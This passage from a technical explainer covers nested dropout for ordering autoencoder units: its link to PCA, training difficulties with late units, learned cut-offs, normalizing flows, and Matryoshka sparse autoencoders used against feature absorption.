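Unit 1 is always kept during training, while unit $j$ is kept only when the cut-off reaches it, in which case units 1 to $j-1$ are kept too. Training can therefore fit unit $j$ to whatever the earlier units leave out, but it can't make unit 1 depend on unit $j$. When a unit is zeroed for an input, that input doesn't affect the unit's weights in that step. After training, the masking stops and a user can use the whole code or any prefix of it.

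Rippel and colleagues draw a separate cut-off for every input. *Re-Bottleneck* (2025), which orders the channels of an audio autoencoder, draws one cut-off for the whole batch, with every length equally likely. If the cut-offs come from the same distribution, the average update is the same either way, but sharing one across the batch makes individual updates noisier.

Rippel and colleagues use a geometric distribution, $p(b)=\rho^{\,b-1}(1-\rho)$, so unit $b$ survives with probability $\rho^{\,b-1}$. With $\rho=0.9$, unit 10 is kept in 39% of draws, unit 50 in 0.6% and unit 100 in 0.003%. Units that late in the order barely train, so they use unit sweeping, which freezes early units once they have converged.

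On average, the steps above minimise

$$C=\sum_{b=1}^{K}p(b)\,L_b,$$

where $L_b$ is the mean reconstruction error from prefix $b$. Each $L_b$ is the loss of an ordinary autoencoder with $b$ units, so nested dropout amounts to training $K$ autoencoders that share their weights. Rippel and colleagues also give a practical interpretation. Suppose a broadcaster sends one code to many recipients, and a share $p(b)$ of them have enough bandwidth for only the first $b$ units. Then $C$ is the average distortion over the audience.

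The random draws in nested dropout are convenient but not essential. *Information-Ordered Bottlenecks for Adaptive Semantic Compression* (2023) treats nested dropout as one case of a loss that covers all widths, with the geometric probabilities as one choice of weights. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, replace the sampled loss of a linear autoencoder with its exact expectation. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, do much the same for units that are quadratic functions of the input, and they weight all prefixes equally. Both methods can avoid sampling because their decoders are linear. Taking the expectation of the expanded squared error just multiplies each product of units $i$ and $j$ by the probability that the cut-off reaches the later of the two.

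### The contrast with ordinary dropout

Ordinary dropout keeps each unit with probability $\theta$, independently of the others, and multiplies the remaining activations by $1/\theta$ to make up for the missing ones. With three units, it can produce eight masks, while nested dropout can produce only three, which keep unit 1, units 1 and 2, or all three units. Relabelling the units doesn't change the expected loss of ordinary dropout, so that loss can't favour one order over another.

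Ordinary dropout in fact tends to make units more equal. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, study a linear network with one hidden layer whose input features are uncorrelated and have unit variance. They show that dropout adds a penalty to the squared error:

$$\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\sum_{i}\lVert u_i\rVert^2\lVert v_i\rVert^2,$$

where $v_i$ is the vector of unit $i$'s incoming weights and $u_i$ the vector of its outgoing weights.

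In an autoencoder that uses the same weights on both sides, the dropout penalty is proportional to the sum of $\lVert u_i\rVert^4$. Rotating the hidden units changes neither the squared error nor the sum of $\lVert u_i\rVert^2$, but it can change how that sum is divided among the units. For example, if a rotation changes the squared norms of two units from 9 and 1 to 5 each, the sum of fourth powers falls from $81+1=82$ to $25+25=50$. Mianjy and colleagues prove that a rotation to equal norms always exists, so every global optimum gives all hidden units weights of the same size. An analyst therefore can't expect ordinary dropout to put a few important units first.

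### How much each unit's gain counts

One can rewrite the objective in terms of what each unit adds. Let $L_0$ be the error with every unit at zero, let $\Delta_b=L_{b-1}-L_b$ be the gain from adding unit $b$, and let $s_b=P(B\ge b)$ be the probability that the cut-off $B$ leaves unit $b$ in place. Then

$$C=L_0-\sum_{b=1}^{K}s_b\,\Delta_b.$$

Rippel and colleagues write the same identity in terms of information. Training an autoencoder approximately maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between input and code, which measures how much the code reveals about the input. Write $\tilde I_b$ for this bound when only prefix $b$ is available. The negative of the objective is then

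$$-C=\tilde I_1+\sum_{b=2}^{K}P(B\ge b)\,\big(\tilde I_b-\tilde I_{b-1}\big).$$

Information added by unit 1 counts in full, and information added by unit $b$ is weighted by the probability of keeping that unit. Since $\tilde I_b$ comes from the reconstruction error, it includes only information that this decoder can use.

The weights $s_b$ never increase with $b$, and $s_{b+1} < s_b$ whenever $p(b)>0$. If $p(b)=0$, units $b$ and $b+1$ have the same weight, and the loss does not distinguish between them. If $p(K)=1$, the method becomes an ordinary autoencoder with no order. Strict ordering therefore requires every cut-off to have a positive probability, however small.

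A unit's gain depends on which units precede it, so falling weights do not prove that the largest gain comes first. In *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models*, Achituve, Dikstein and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula for a world model, a network that predicts how its surroundings will respond to actions. They show that putting the blocks of units with larger gains earlier minimises the expected error if the gains are additive and do not depend on the order of the blocks. They also say that training the whole model jointly may not produce this order.

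### Why a linear autoencoder recovers PCA

For linear autoencoders, the optimum has a simple form. Suppose the data have mean zero and an invertible covariance matrix, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1>\lambda_2>\dots>\lambda_D$ and unit eigenvectors $q_1,\dots,q_D$. Let $e_j$ be the encoder weights of unit $j$ and $d_j$ its decoder weights. The reconstruction from prefix $b$ is $A_b\,y$, with

$$A_b=\sum_{j=1}^{b}d_je_j^{\top}.$$

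This matrix has rank at most $b$, meaning that its outputs span at most $b$ dimensions. A classical result says that the best reconstruction of this rank is the projection onto the first $b$ principal components,

$$P_b=\sum_{j=1}^{b}q_jq_j^{\top},$$

with an error of $\lambda_{b+1}+\dots+\lambda_D$. No other matrix of rank $b$ does as well when $\lambda_b$ and $\lambda_{b+1}$ differ.

The argument then takes three steps.

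- A single set of weights minimises every prefix loss at once. Setting $e_j=d_j=q_j$ gives $A_b=P_b$ for all $b$, because the best $b$ directions are also the first $b$ of the best $b+1$.
- Every optimum must therefore do the same. All the $p(b)$ are positive, so a solution that missed the minimum of even one $L_b$ would have a higher total loss than PCA.
- It follows that $A_b=P_b$ for every $b$ at any optimum. Subtracting the best fit of rank $b-1$ from the best fit of rank $b$ leaves

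$$d_be_b^{\top}=A_b-A_{b-1}=P_b-P_{b-1}=q_bq_b^{\top}.$$

So $d_b$ must be $q_b$ times some nonzero scalar, and $e_b$ must be $q_b$ divided by the same scalar. Unit $b$ therefore holds the $b$-th principal component, up to scale and sign. An ordinary autoencoder only has to satisfy $A_K=P_K$, so its units can each combine several principal components.

The subtraction argument is this text's own working. Rippel and colleagues reach PCA through three theorems, which allow a linear or sigmoid encoder with a linear decoder:

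1. Every optimum of the nested problem is also an optimum of the ordinary autoencoder. In this setting the order costs nothing in reconstruction from the full code.
2. At every optimum, the code equals the principal component scores multiplied by a matrix $T$ with a special property. For each $b$, its upper left $b\times b$ block is invertible, and the inverse of that block is the upper left block of $T^{-1}$.
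3. If the columns of the decoder are orthonormal (perpendicular and of unit length), the only optimum is PCA, with the components in decreasing order of eigenvalue.

The second theorem rules out permutations, since any permutation other than the identity has an upper left block with no inverse. The subtraction argument gives a tighter result, namely that $T$ must be diagonal, and the equations in the paper's proof of the second theorem already imply this. Consider

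$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which meets the stated condition and makes unit 1 the sum of both component scores. With eigenvalues of 18 and 2, as in the two-unit example, the loss of prefix 1 would be 4, while PCA achieves 2. So the second theorem describes a form that every optimum has, but some codes of that form are not optimal.

The solution in the third theorem is unique only up to signs, because flipping the sign of a unit and of its decoder weights doesn't change the output. Uniqueness also requires the eigenvalues to differ. Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023), in *σ-PCA*, stress that PCA cannot separate directions with equal variance. If the nuisance in the two-unit example had the same variance as the concept, $x_1$ and $x_2$ would be uncorrelated, every direction would have variance 2, and nested dropout would not favor any of them.

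In *Ordering Dimensions with Nested Dropout Normalizing Flows*, Bekasov and Murray (2020) tested nested dropout on a small numerical example. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that maps data to simple random noise with the same number of dimensions and is trained to assign high probability to the data. Bekasov and Murray fitted a linear flow to three-dimensional data with variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 along its principal axes. Without nested dropout, the mean squared error was 0.321 when reconstructing the data from the first unit and 0.240 from the first two. With nested dropout, the errors fell to 0.037 and 0.003, the same as for PCA, and the likelihood of the data did not change.

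That test had only three dimensions. Bao and colleagues show that in larger linear autoencoders, gradient descent finds the right subspace quickly but takes much longer to rotate the units within it to align with individual components. The reconstruction error may already be low while the units still mix several components, so a low error doesn't show that the rotation is finished.

### Order as importance to the loss

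In the two-unit example, $x_1=c+n$ and $x_2=c-n$, the concept $c$ has variance 1 and the nuisance $n$ has variance 9. An autoencoder with two code units takes $(x_1,x_2)$ as input. Its decoder is orthonormal, so each code unit holds the projection of the input onto one direction. Both cut-offs have probability ½.

The total variance of the input is 20. Both units together reconstruct the input perfectly, so $L_2=0$. The loss of prefix 1 is the variance that unit 1 does not reconstruct.

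| Unit 1 holds | Variance of unit 1 | Loss of prefix 1 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nuisance, $\sqrt2\,n$ | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| $x_1$ | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| The concept, $\sqrt2\,c$ | 2 | 18 | 9 |

If unit 1's direction makes an angle $\varphi$ with the nuisance direction, the expected loss is $1+8\sin^2\varphi$. This loss is smallest at $\varphi=0$, so training puts the nuisance first and the concept last. Other prefix distributions give the same order, as long as both cut-offs have positive probability.

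Ordinary dropout with $\theta=½$ would give all three rows the same average squared error. It doubles the value of a surviving unit, so that unit overshoots by its original value, while a dropped unit falls short by the same amount. The squared error is therefore the sum of the squared projections, which averages 20 in every row.

Suppose the nested masks stay the same, but a linear decoder only has to predict $c$. If unit 1 holds the concept, both prefixes predict it perfectly and the expected loss is 0. If unit 1 holds $x_1$, the best linear prediction of $c$ is $x_1/10$, which leaves an error of 0.9 and an expected loss of 0.45. If unit 1 holds the nuisance, prefix 1 doesn't help predict $c$, so its error is 1 and the expected loss is 0.5. The concept moves from last place to first, although the data and masks are the same.

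A unit's position thus reflects its importance to the training loss. Even when the task is reconstruction, the order depends on how the loss measures error. If it weighted errors along the concept's direction more than nine times as heavily as errors along the nuisance direction, the concept would come first. In an autoencoder trained on a network's activations, concepts with low variance are likely to come late, even if the network's behaviour depends heavily on them.

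Training for a single concept also leaves the rest of the layer unordered. Once unit 1 predicts $c$ perfectly, unit 2 can't reduce the loss any further, so the loss doesn't determine what unit 2 encodes.

### What fails to carry over to deep networks

The formula for the weighted gains holds for any network and any loss. The PCA result also requires one set of weights that minimises every prefix loss at once, and a unique minimum for each prefix. A deep network may not meet either condition, and Rippel and colleagues do not prove a uniqueness theorem for deep networks.

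The two-unit example shows how uniqueness can fail. Let unit 1 hold $n$ and unit 2 hold $c+n$, with a decoder that can compute any function of the code. With both units, the decoder can recover $c$ by subtraction and reconstruct the input exactly. It can also detect when the mask has removed unit 2, because $c+n$ is never zero, in which case it makes the best possible guess from $n$. The prefix losses are 2 and 0, the same as for PCA. But unit 2 now holds the mixture $x_1$, so the concept can't be read reliably from it with a single threshold.

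A linear decoder can't use this code as well because it has to apply the same weights to unit 1 whether or not unit 2 is present. The weights that reconstruct the input from both units would raise the loss of prefix 1 from 2 to 20. With a deep decoder, later units may be interpretable only in combination with earlier ones, so an analyst should read the whole prefix before concluding that a concept is absent from unit $b$.

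A single continuous unit can also hold much more than one concept. If unit 1 holds $x_1$, a decoder that works like a lookup table can reconstruct the whole input from it, not just $c$. The expected loss is then 0, compared with 1 for the code that puts the nuisance first, so nested dropout with a flexible decoder would favour the mixed unit.

The same trick works for continuous quantities. Alternating the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 stores both as 0.1324, and with unlimited precision a single number could hold any number of others. Trained networks are unlikely to pack so many values into one unit, since the decoder's output would have to change sharply with tiny changes in the unit, and noise would destroy the later digits. A binary unit can hold at most one bit, which makes the length of a binary prefix easier to interpret. For continuous units, a short prefix shows that a particular decoder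 needs few coordinates, but not that the content is simple.

Ordering the units may also worsen a deep network's performance in some respects. Bekasov and Murray trained a deep flow on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Nested dropout greatly improved reconstruction from fewer than about 250 of the 1,024 units but reduced the likelihood of the test data by about 4%. Four other settings of the method all gave higher likelihoods, and one of these was no lower than the ordinary flow's. *Channel-wise Vector Quantization* (2026) tested nested dropout in an image tokenizer, a network that turns pictures into sequences of discrete symbols. Reconstruction quality stayed about the same as the share of nested dropout rose from 0% to 50%, and image generation was better at 25% and 50% than at 0%.

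Nested dropout does produce an order in practice. *From Core to Detail* (2026) trained six flows with nested dropout and then ranked their units by entropy. Between 289 and 296 of the 300 highest-ranked units were among the first 300 by index, and the top ten included at least nine of the first ten. Both orderings describe the units' role in representing the data as a whole, so their agreement doesn't show whether any unit matches a concept a person would name.

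Achituve and colleagues tested their model on a system whose variables they knew: the positions and velocities of two damped oscillators. Their model had eight code units and learned its own prefix distribution. A linear readout from the first four units explained 98.3% of the variance in the system's state, and the remaining units added little. Without the ordering method, a readout from all the units explained 90.4% in an eight-unit model and 98.0% in a four-unit model. The published figures come from one training run, though the paper reports consistent results from several others.

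Achituve and colleagues had to rotate the four leading units to match them to the four variables, and they caution that the method does not guarantee one variable per unit. The prefix had the right length and content, but an analyst who inspected its units one at a time could still have missed the variables. PCA has the same limitation when several concepts share a subspace and none lies along a principal axis.

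### The image experiments

Rippel and colleagues tested nested dropout on small colour photographs, mainly for compression and search. In an autoencoder with 100 binary units, trained on CIFAR-10 images, units with higher indices detected finer patterns. In a larger autoencoder with 1,024 binary units, reconstructions improved steadily as the code grew from 16 to 1,024 bits. Each original image takes 24,576 bits.

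"Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout" uses ordered binary codes as paths through a tree to search for images. Images that share their first few bits are roughly similar, and each further bit narrows the group. With 2,048-bit codes, looking up an image among a million took 200 microseconds on average, about 15,000 times faster than comparing its code with every other code.

The comparison most relevant to locating units was with an autoencoder that had the same architecture but no nested dropout. Rippel and colleagues shortened its code either by cutting it off at a given unit in the arbitrary order that training had produced, or by first ranking the trained units with Optimal Brain Damage, which estimates how much removing a unit would raise the loss. They also used JPEG compression as a baseline, although they note that it is poorly suited to images this small. They report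 the results only as curves of error against code length, without a numerical summary.

Ranking units after training is at a disadvantage because it can reorder the units but can't change what they represent. If the ordinary autoencoder in the two-unit example learned $x_1$ and $x_2$ as its code, keeping either unit would leave a loss of 10, while nested dropout reaches 2 with one unit. Part of any advantage for nested dropout in the image comparison could therefore come from better directions, which an analyst might also get by rotating the trained code. Bao and colleagues point out that this is easy for a linear autoencoder, because a standard matrix decomposition of the code recovers the principal directions once training has found the right subspace. The image comparison would have been a fairer test of nested dropout in deep networks if it had included PCA on the ordinary autoencoder's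 code as a baseline.

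## Getting the later units to train

Concepts with low variance tend to come late in the order, where units get the least training. With a geometric prefix distribution at a rate of 0.9, unit 100 is kept for an average of 0.3 images in a batch of 10,000.

A slower decay lets more units train, but the last units of a longer code are still rarely kept. Rippel and colleagues trained a 512-unit code for image search with a decay rate of 0.97, in two passes through 79 million images. With plain sampling at that rate, unit 512 would be kept for about 28 of the 159 million training examples.

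### Freezing the early units

Unit sweeping works because early units hardly depend on much later ones. Unit 50 rarely survives dropout, so unit 1 mostly trains without it and converges early. The researcher then freezes unit 1's weights, does the same for unit 2 once it converges, and continues through the code.

Freezing makes unit 100 survive more often only if training also skips cut-offs inside the frozen part, which leave no unfrozen unit to train. Rippel and colleagues do not state this step explicitly, but they say that sampling units this late is very unlikely without sweeping. The step is easy with the geometric distribution because it is memoryless. Once the first 90 units are frozen and cut-offs start at 91, unit 100 survives in 39% of draws, as often as unit 10 did at the start.

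The published evidence for sweeping is thin. Rippel and colleagues show pictures of the 100 learned filters with and without it, but no numerical comparison. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) use a simpler "clockwork" schedule that freezes one more unit after a fixed number of epochs (passes through the data). They say it improved stability and recovery of the right order on synthetic data, but they did not use it on language model activations. In a deep autoencoder, there is also a risk that a frozen unit's activation will drift, because the unit takes its input from layers it shares with other units, and those layers keep training.

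Sweeping also greatly lengthens training, as Bertens (2016) points out in *Rank Ordered Autoencoders*, and *Channel-wise Vector Quantization* calls it too computationally demanding for modern deep learning. Bertens avoids sampling. His method sorts the units by activation for each input, adds their contributions to the reconstruction one at a time, and compares every partial sum with the input. Every unit then gets its own error signal at every step. However, the order differs for each input, so no fixed prefix holds the most important units for the whole dataset. Bertens considers this flexibility an advantage, but it makes the method less useful for finding a concept by unit number.

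Rare survival also makes regularisation, the penalty that keeps weights small, too strong for late units. The penalty acts on every unit at every step, while the reconstruction gradient of unit $b$ shrinks with its survival probability. Suppose units 1 and 100 would have equal reconstruction gradients apart from their difference in survival, and the penalty's gradient is 1% of the reconstruction gradient for unit 1. For unit 100, the penalty's gradient is then about 340 times the reconstruction gradient, and it will push that unit's weights towards zero. Rippel and colleagues therefore give each unit its own penalty coefficient and adjust it during training to keep the ratio of the two gradients fixed. This stops the penalty from outweighing the reconstruction gradients of late units, but those gradients stay just as small.

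### Changing the prefix distribution

Why not simply let late units survive more often? The difficulty is that order depends on where the cuts fall. Take a linear autoencoder whose units hold the principal components, with variances $\lambda_1>\lambda_2>\dots$, and rotate units $b$ and $b+1$ into each other by an angle $\varphi$. Only a cut-off at exactly $b$ separates the two, so only that prefix loses accuracy, and the expected loss rises by

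$$p(b)\,(\lambda_b-\lambda_{b+1})\,\sin^2\varphi.$$

In the two-unit example, the variances are 18 and 2 and $p(1)=½$, which gives the $8\sin^2\varphi$ found earlier. A good prefix distribution must keep each unit often enough for it to learn, and cut between neighbours often enough to separate them. The table below compares five distributions over 100 units.

| Prefix distribution | Unit 50 survives | Unit 100 survives | Cut between 10 and 11 | Cut between 99 and 100 |
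|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, rate 0.9 | 0.6% | 0.003% | 3.9% | 0.0003% |
| Geometric, rate 0.99 | 61% | 37% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Uniform | 51% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Uniform over five groups of 20 | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Uniform in a quarter of draws, otherwise no cut | 88% | 75% | 0.25% | 0.25% |

At a rate of 0.9, the geometric distribution separates neighbouring units more strongly than the uniform one up to units 22 and 23, and more weakly after that. The uniform distribution separates units 99 and 100 about 3,000 times more strongly. Raising the rate to 0.99 is an easy fix for a code of this length, but it weakens the separation among the first units.

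Like *Re-Bottleneck*, *AnyBottle* (2026) uses uniform cut-offs. It applies them to an image classifier that bases its prediction on a list of concepts. A search first chooses and orders the concepts, and nested dropout then retrains only the predictor that uses them. Late concepts can't end up untrained, because each concept has its activation before nested training begins. The classifier can then go through the concepts in order and stop once its confidence in one class passes a threshold, so easy images need fewer concepts than hard ones.

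Grouped cut-offs don't order the units within a group. Rotating two units in the same group does not change the loss, so training can leave them mixed. This may be acceptable to an analyst who only wants to know which block of 20 units holds a concept. Mixing nested and ordinary training, as in the last row, keeps late units active but weakens the separation everywhere. *Channel-wise Vector Quantization*, which mixes the two, concludes that a moderate degree of order is enough for image generation. Finding a concept in a particular unit may require more order.

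### Exact expectations and slow rotation

Bao and colleagues say that sampling noise prevents ordinary nested dropout from settling on the exact principal subspace. They remove the noise by using the exact expected loss of a linear autoencoder. But this loss has the same average gradient as the sampled one, so late units still have little effect on it.

Bao and colleagues measure the remaining difficulty by the condition number, the ratio of the loss's steepest curvature to its shallowest at the optimum. Gradient descent needs steps small enough for the steepest direction, so it moves slowly along the shallowest, and the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the ratio. Rescaling the first component has a curvature of at least $2\lambda_1$. Rotating units $b$ and $b+1$ into each other has a curvature of at most $p(b)(\lambda_b-\lambda_{b+1})/4$. The condition number is therefore at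 least

$$\frac{8\lambda_1}{p(b)\,(\lambda_b-\lambda_{b+1})}.$$

For the two-unit example this is 18. For 100 units and a geometric rate of 0.9, the last pair alone raises it above 2.4 million.

A better prefix distribution helps only up to a point. Even if the researcher knew all the variances and chose the best possible probabilities, the condition number for $K$ units would exceed

$$\frac{8\lambda_1(K-1)^2}{\lambda_1-\lambda_K},$$

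which is always more than $8(K-1)^2$. That comes to about 2,900 for 20 units, 78,000 for 100 and 2 million for 500.

Bao and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 1,000 dimensions and codes of 2 to 500 units. They counted the epochs each method needed to reduce its alignment distance to 0.3. This distance is 1 minus the average squared cosine between each principal component and the unit that matches it best. A distance of 0.3 is a lenient target because every component can still lie 33° away from its unit. With a standard momentum optimiser, exact nested dropout scaled poorly as the code grew. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, sped up training, but with large codes exact nested dropout still did not reach the target within 50,000 epochs.

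Their remedy, the rotation augmented gradient, adds a small rotation to each ordinary gradient step:

1. Compute the covariance between every pair of code units.
2. Build a matrix $A$ with half the covariance of units $i$ and $j$ in row $i$, column $j$ when $i<j$, and minus half of it when $i>j$. The diagonal is zero.
3. Besides the usual update, multiply the encoder weights by $I+\alpha A$ and the decoder weights by $I-\alpha A$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

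In the two-unit example, suppose the code holds $x_1=c+n$ and $x_2=c-n$, whose covariance is −8. With $\alpha=0.01$, the rotation changes unit 1 to $x_1-0.04x_2=0.96c+1.04n$ and unit 2 to $x_2+0.04x_1=1.04c-0.96n$. This moves unit 1 towards the high-variance nuisance and unit 2 towards the concept. The decoder undoes the rotation up to terms in $\alpha^2$, so the reconstruction stays the same and the two parts of the update don't interfere.

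Close to the solution, the remaining correlations shrink at a rate set by the smallest gap between the components' variances. This rate doesn't depend directly on the number of units or on a prefix distribution, although longer codes often have smaller gaps. In the experiments, the method scaled much better than nested dropout. However, it sorts units by variance, which is the right criterion only in the linear case. With a deep decoder, a unit's variance doesn't determine how much it contributes to the reconstruction.

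The slow rotation probably matters for deep networks too, although the bounds do not cover them. In the linear case, applying PCA to an ordinary autoencoder's code avoids the slow rotation, but deep networks have no equally simple shortcut.

### Learning the prefix distribution

Cui, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Nested Dropout*, argue that hand-picked probabilities fix each unit's importance before training starts. They describe the mask as a chain of decisions. Unit 1 always survives, and unit $i$ survives with probability $\pi_i$ if unit $i-1$ did, so its overall survival probability is $\pi_1\pi_2\cdots\pi_i$. Setting every $\pi_i$ after the first to the same value gives the geometric distribution.

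Gradient descent can't adjust these probabilities through a hard cut, so Cui and colleagues replace the hard cut with a soft one, which they call the Downhill distribution. Each draw produces positive numbers $c_1,\dots,c_K$ that sum to 1, and the mask for unit $i$ is 1 minus the sum of the numbers before $c_i$. With three units and a draw of (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), the mask is (1, 0.9, 0.2). A temperature controls how steeply the mask falls, and at temperatures near zero the mask becomes a hard cut. The mask changes smoothly with the probabilities, so training can adjust them along with the weights.

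The reconstruction loss alone would be a poor guide for this adjustment because, if longer prefixes reconstruct better, the loss is lowest when every unit always survives, which leaves the units unordered. Cui and colleagues prevent this with a Bayesian prior over masks and a penalty for departing from it. Someone still has to choose the prior, but that choice no longer fixes the exact probabilities.

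Learned cut-offs reportedly gave better accuracy and calibration than fixed nested dropout in classifiers of adjustable size, and better reconstruction and more varied samples in an image autoencoder. These results support using learned cut-offs to improve performance, but they don't show that single units become easier to interpret. An analyst should also inspect the learned cut-off probabilities, because neighbouring units with almost no cuts between them have no reliable order.

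### Order and likelihood in normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is invertible, so all its units together reconstruct the input exactly. Bekasov and Murray train a flow to minimize the negative log-likelihood of the data plus $\lambda$ times the reconstruction error from a random prefix of the units, where $\lambda$ is a weight the researcher chooses. The two terms need not conflict in a linear flow, because the units follow a normal distribution that looks the same in every direction. Rotating the units therefore leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the second term can determine their order.

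The result still depends on how the flow represents its linear map. The version that matched PCA exactly on three-dimensional data used a learned rotation. A second version used two triangular matrices and a random permutation that stayed fixed during training. With nested dropout, its error in reconstructing the data from two units fell from 0.051 to 0.008, compared with 0.003 for PCA. The result varied with the permutation.

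For clothing images, Bekasov and Murray used a geometric rate of 0.999, so the last of the 1,024 units was kept in 36% of draws. Changing the rate made little difference to reconstruction, while a larger $\lambda$ improved it noticeably. Because the architecture put the last quarter of the variables through more transformations than the rest, they reversed the numbering before applying nested dropout. They suspect that $\lambda$ and the rate control the loss of likelihood, but their small search showed no clear pattern, which they say may be due to variation between runs.

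Training took about twice as long as for an ordinary flow, because each step runs the network in both directions. Flows that are slow to invert are impractical to train this way.

*From Core to Detail* compares how many features different methods reproduce when retrained from a new seed. On photographs of faces, nested dropout flows reproduced 9 features and ordinary flows none. The paper's own method, which penalises non-perpendicular features and ranks them after training, reproduced up to 150. The method's developers ran the comparison themselves, but the gap is large. The nested dropout flows had sorted their units well by importance, so a good ranking evidently doesn't guarantee the same features in every run.

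### Signs of failure

Late units that never change are the easiest failure to detect. The researcher can compare the saved initial weights with the final ones and count how many examples each unit was kept for. With unit sweeping, this check has to cover the period before each unit freezes. A probe may be able to read a concept even from an untrained unit, because the unit's activation is a random function of the input. An analyst who plots a prefix curve should therefore plot one for the untrained network too.

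The training loss gives late units almost no weight, so it can be low even when they have learned nothing. A better check is to compute the loss of each prefix separately on held-out data. If the losses stop falling after unit 40, either the later units have failed to train or the first 40 already hold everything the decoder can use. Training an ordinary autoencoder of the same size helps distinguish these cases. If it does better than the full nested code, the late units have failed to capture some useful information. For a linear autoencoder this points to a training failure, since ordering the units doesn't raise the full-code loss at the optimum, but in a deep network the ordering itself may cause the gap. Losses that rise with prefix length suggest that untrained units are adding noise. The full-code comparison doesn't work for a flow, because its reconstruction error with the full code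 is always zero.

To compare the order between seeds, Wang and colleagues match each unit in one run with a unit in the other so that the average cosine between their decoder weights is as high as possible. They then compute the rank correlation between the two numberings,

$$1-\frac{6\sum_j (j-\mu(j))^2}{K(K^2-1)},$$

where $\mu(j)$ is the position of unit $j$'s partner. With five units, swapping the first two gives 0.9, and swapping the first and last gives −0.6. The researcher should report the average cosine as well, because a rank correlation between poorly matched units means little. It also helps to compute both numbers for short prefixes, since early units may agree even when late ones don't. Some disagreement is unavoidable if several directions matter equally to the loss.

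The researcher can test the training setup on a linear case, where PCA gives the correct answer. The researcher replaces the encoder and decoder with linear maps and keeps the same optimiser and prefix distribution. Bao and colleagues compare the result with PCA using two distances, one for the subspace and one for the alignment of individual units. If the units in the two-unit example hold $x_1$ and $x_2$, the subspace distance is 0 but the alignment distance is 0.5, which shows that the rotation isn't finished. The alignment distance ignores the order of the units, so the researcher has to check separately that unit $b$ matches component $b$. The test should use about as many units as the real code, because three well-separated components are easy to recover even with settings that would fail on 500.

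## Ordered dictionaries for a model that is already trained

Most researchers who look for concepts in a language model can't retrain it, so they fit a separate code, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to the activations of one layer. An SAE is a wide one-layer network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few active features, or latents. It can have tens of thousands of latents, numbered as arbitrarily as hidden units, but nested training can put them in order too.

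### How an SAE loses a general concept

For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes an activation $f_j(x)$ for each latent $j$, and most of these are zero. The decoder then adds up

$$\hat x=b+\sum_{j} f_j(x)\,d_j,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and $d_j$ is the direction of latent $j$. Together, the directions form a dictionary. It usually contains many more directions than the layer has units, because superposition lets a layer store more features than it has units. With so many directions to choose from, the SAE could rebuild any activation in countless ways, so training also limits how many latents may be active. The BatchTopK rule, for example, keeps the $B\times K$ largest activations in a batch of $B$ inputs and sets the rest to zero, which leaves an average of $K$ active latents per input.

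Sparsity is an imperfect proxy for interpretability, as a small example shows. Suppose a layer stores "this is a female name" along a unit vector $u$ and "this is the name Lily" along a perpendicular unit vector $v$. The activation is then $u+v$ on Lily and $u$ on every other female name. Suppose also that one female name in five is Lily. Two latents can reconstruct these activations without error in two ways.

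| Dictionary | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Active latents per name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | $u$, active on all female names | $v$, active on Lily | 1.2 |
| Absorbed | $u$, active on all female names except Lily | $u+v$, active on Lily | 1.0 |

Neither dictionary makes any reconstruction error, but the second uses fewer active latents, so a sparsity penalty favours it. Its first latent appears to detect female names but does not activate on Lily. An analyst who ablates that latent to remove the concept will therefore leave the concept in place on one name in five. This failure is known as feature absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* as a general latent developing holes where more specific latents have taken over.

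Feature splitting goes further and replaces the general latent with several specific ones. If the layer also stores which of the other names it has read, a larger dictionary can give Mary, Jane and Lily a latent each and include $u$ in all three directions. Every latent is then easy to interpret, but none represents female names in general. Both problems tend to get worse as dictionaries grow. Bussmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which only a third of the latents in a doubled dictionary represented new concepts, while the rest represented old ones more sparsely.

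### The Matryoshka objective

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, has to rebuild the activation several times, each time from a longer prefix of its latents. The researcher chooses a list $\mathcal M$ of prefix lengths that ends with the whole dictionary, and training minimises

$$\mathcal L(x)=\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\Big\lVert x-b-\sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j(x)\,d_j\Big\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}(x).$$

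The last term is a standard addition that discourages dead latents, which never activate. All the reconstructions use the same latent activations, so the encoder runs only once per input. Each longer reconstruction adds one more group of latents to the previous sum.

Apart from the auxiliary term and a constant factor, this is the expected loss of nested dropout when the cut-offs in $\mathcal M$ are equally likely and all others have zero probability. With five prefixes, latents in the first group contribute to all five reconstructions, and those in the last group contribute to only one.

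The Lily example with $\mathcal M=\{1,2\}$ shows why an early latent can't rely on a later one. Prefix 1 must reconstruct the input without latent 2. On Lily, prefix 1 of the separate dictionary misses only $v$, a squared error of 1. In the absorbed dictionary, latent 1 doesn't activate on Lily, so prefix 1 misses all of $u+v$, a squared error of 2.

| Dictionary | Loss of prefix 1 | Loss of prefix 2 | Total |
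|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Absorbed | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

If each active latent also adds a penalty $\lambda$, the totals become $0.2+1.2\lambda$ and $0.4+\lambda$. The separate dictionary has the lower total for any $\lambda$ below 1. Without the prefix 1 term, the absorbed dictionary has the lower total for any positive $\lambda$.

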